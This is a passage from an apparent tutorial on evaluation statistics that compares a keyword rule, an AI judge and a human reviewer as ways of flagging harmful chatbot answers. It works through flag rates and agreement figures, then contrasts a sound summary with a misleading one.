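| no | no | no | 760 |
| flag | flag | flag | 80 |
| flag | no | no | 60 |
| no | flag | no | 40 |
| no | no | flag | 10 |
| flag | flag | no | 10 |
| flag | no | flag | 5 |
| no | flag | flag | 35 |

Adding the rows in which each method flags the answer gives the flag rates:

- K: 80 + 60 + 10 + 5 = 155, or 15.5%
- J: 80 + 40 + 10 + 35 = 165, or 16.5%
- H: 80 + 10 + 5 + 35 = 130, or 13.0%

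The rows in which two methods differ give the pairwise disagreement counts:

| Pair | Only the first flags | Only the second flags | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| K and J | 60 + 5 = 65 | 40 + 35 = 75 | 140 |
| K and H | 60 + 10 = 70 | 10 + 35 = 45 | 115 |
| J and H | 40 + 10 = 50 | 10 + 5 = 15 | 65 |

The counts sum to 320, which is twice the 160 disputed answers. J flags 80 + 35 = 115 of the 130 answers that H flags, so its positive agreement with H is 88.5%. It passes 760 + 60 = 820 of the 870 that H passes, so its negative agreement is 94.3%. K's positive agreement with H is 85/130 (65.4%), and its negative agreement is 800/870 (92.0%).

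A good summary of these results might read as follows, with the vote-pattern table beside it and the phrase list, the judge's model version and the full prompt in an appendix:

> K searches for listed phrases, while J and H assess whether an answer would help someone cause harm. All three methods returned a verdict on all 1,000 answers, and they disagreed on 160. K flagged 15.5% of answers, J 16.5% and H 13.0%. H is the benchmark because the release limit refers to human judgment, but no second reviewer has checked H's verdicts. J flagged 115 of the 130 answers that H flagged (88.5%; 95% interval 81.8% to 92.9%) and passed 820 of the 870 that H passed (94.3%; 92.5% to 95.6%). J and H disagreed on 65 answers. J flagged 50 of these and H flagged the other 15. K flagged 85 of the 130 answers that H flagged (65.4%; 56.9% to 73.0%). In a second run, J gave the same verdict on 980 answers. Only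 H's rate is below the 15% limit, and its interval (11.1% to 15.2%) includes the limit, so these results do not establish that the chatbot meets it.

The next summary uses only correct figures from the same table, but it is misleading:

> Three methods gave similar harm rates, between 13.0% and 16.5%, and all three agreed on 84% of answers. The judge matched the human reviewer on 93.5% of answers. The keyword rule's harm rate was even closer, only 2.5 points from the reviewer's, so the rule can replace human review in future tests.

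The range of harm rates makes the methods look more alike than they are. All three flagged the same 80 answers (8.0%), but 240 (24.0%) were flagged by at least one. The 84% agreement among all three is high mainly because none of them flagged the other 760 answers. Similarly, a judge that never flagged anything would match the reviewer on 87% of answers, so 93.5% agreement with the reviewer is less impressive than it looks.

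The recommendation to use the keyword rule is the most serious mistake. K's rate is close to H's because the 70 answers that only K flagged largely cancel the 45 that only H flagged. If the company replaced its reviewer with the rule, it would miss more than a third of the answers the reviewer considers harmful.
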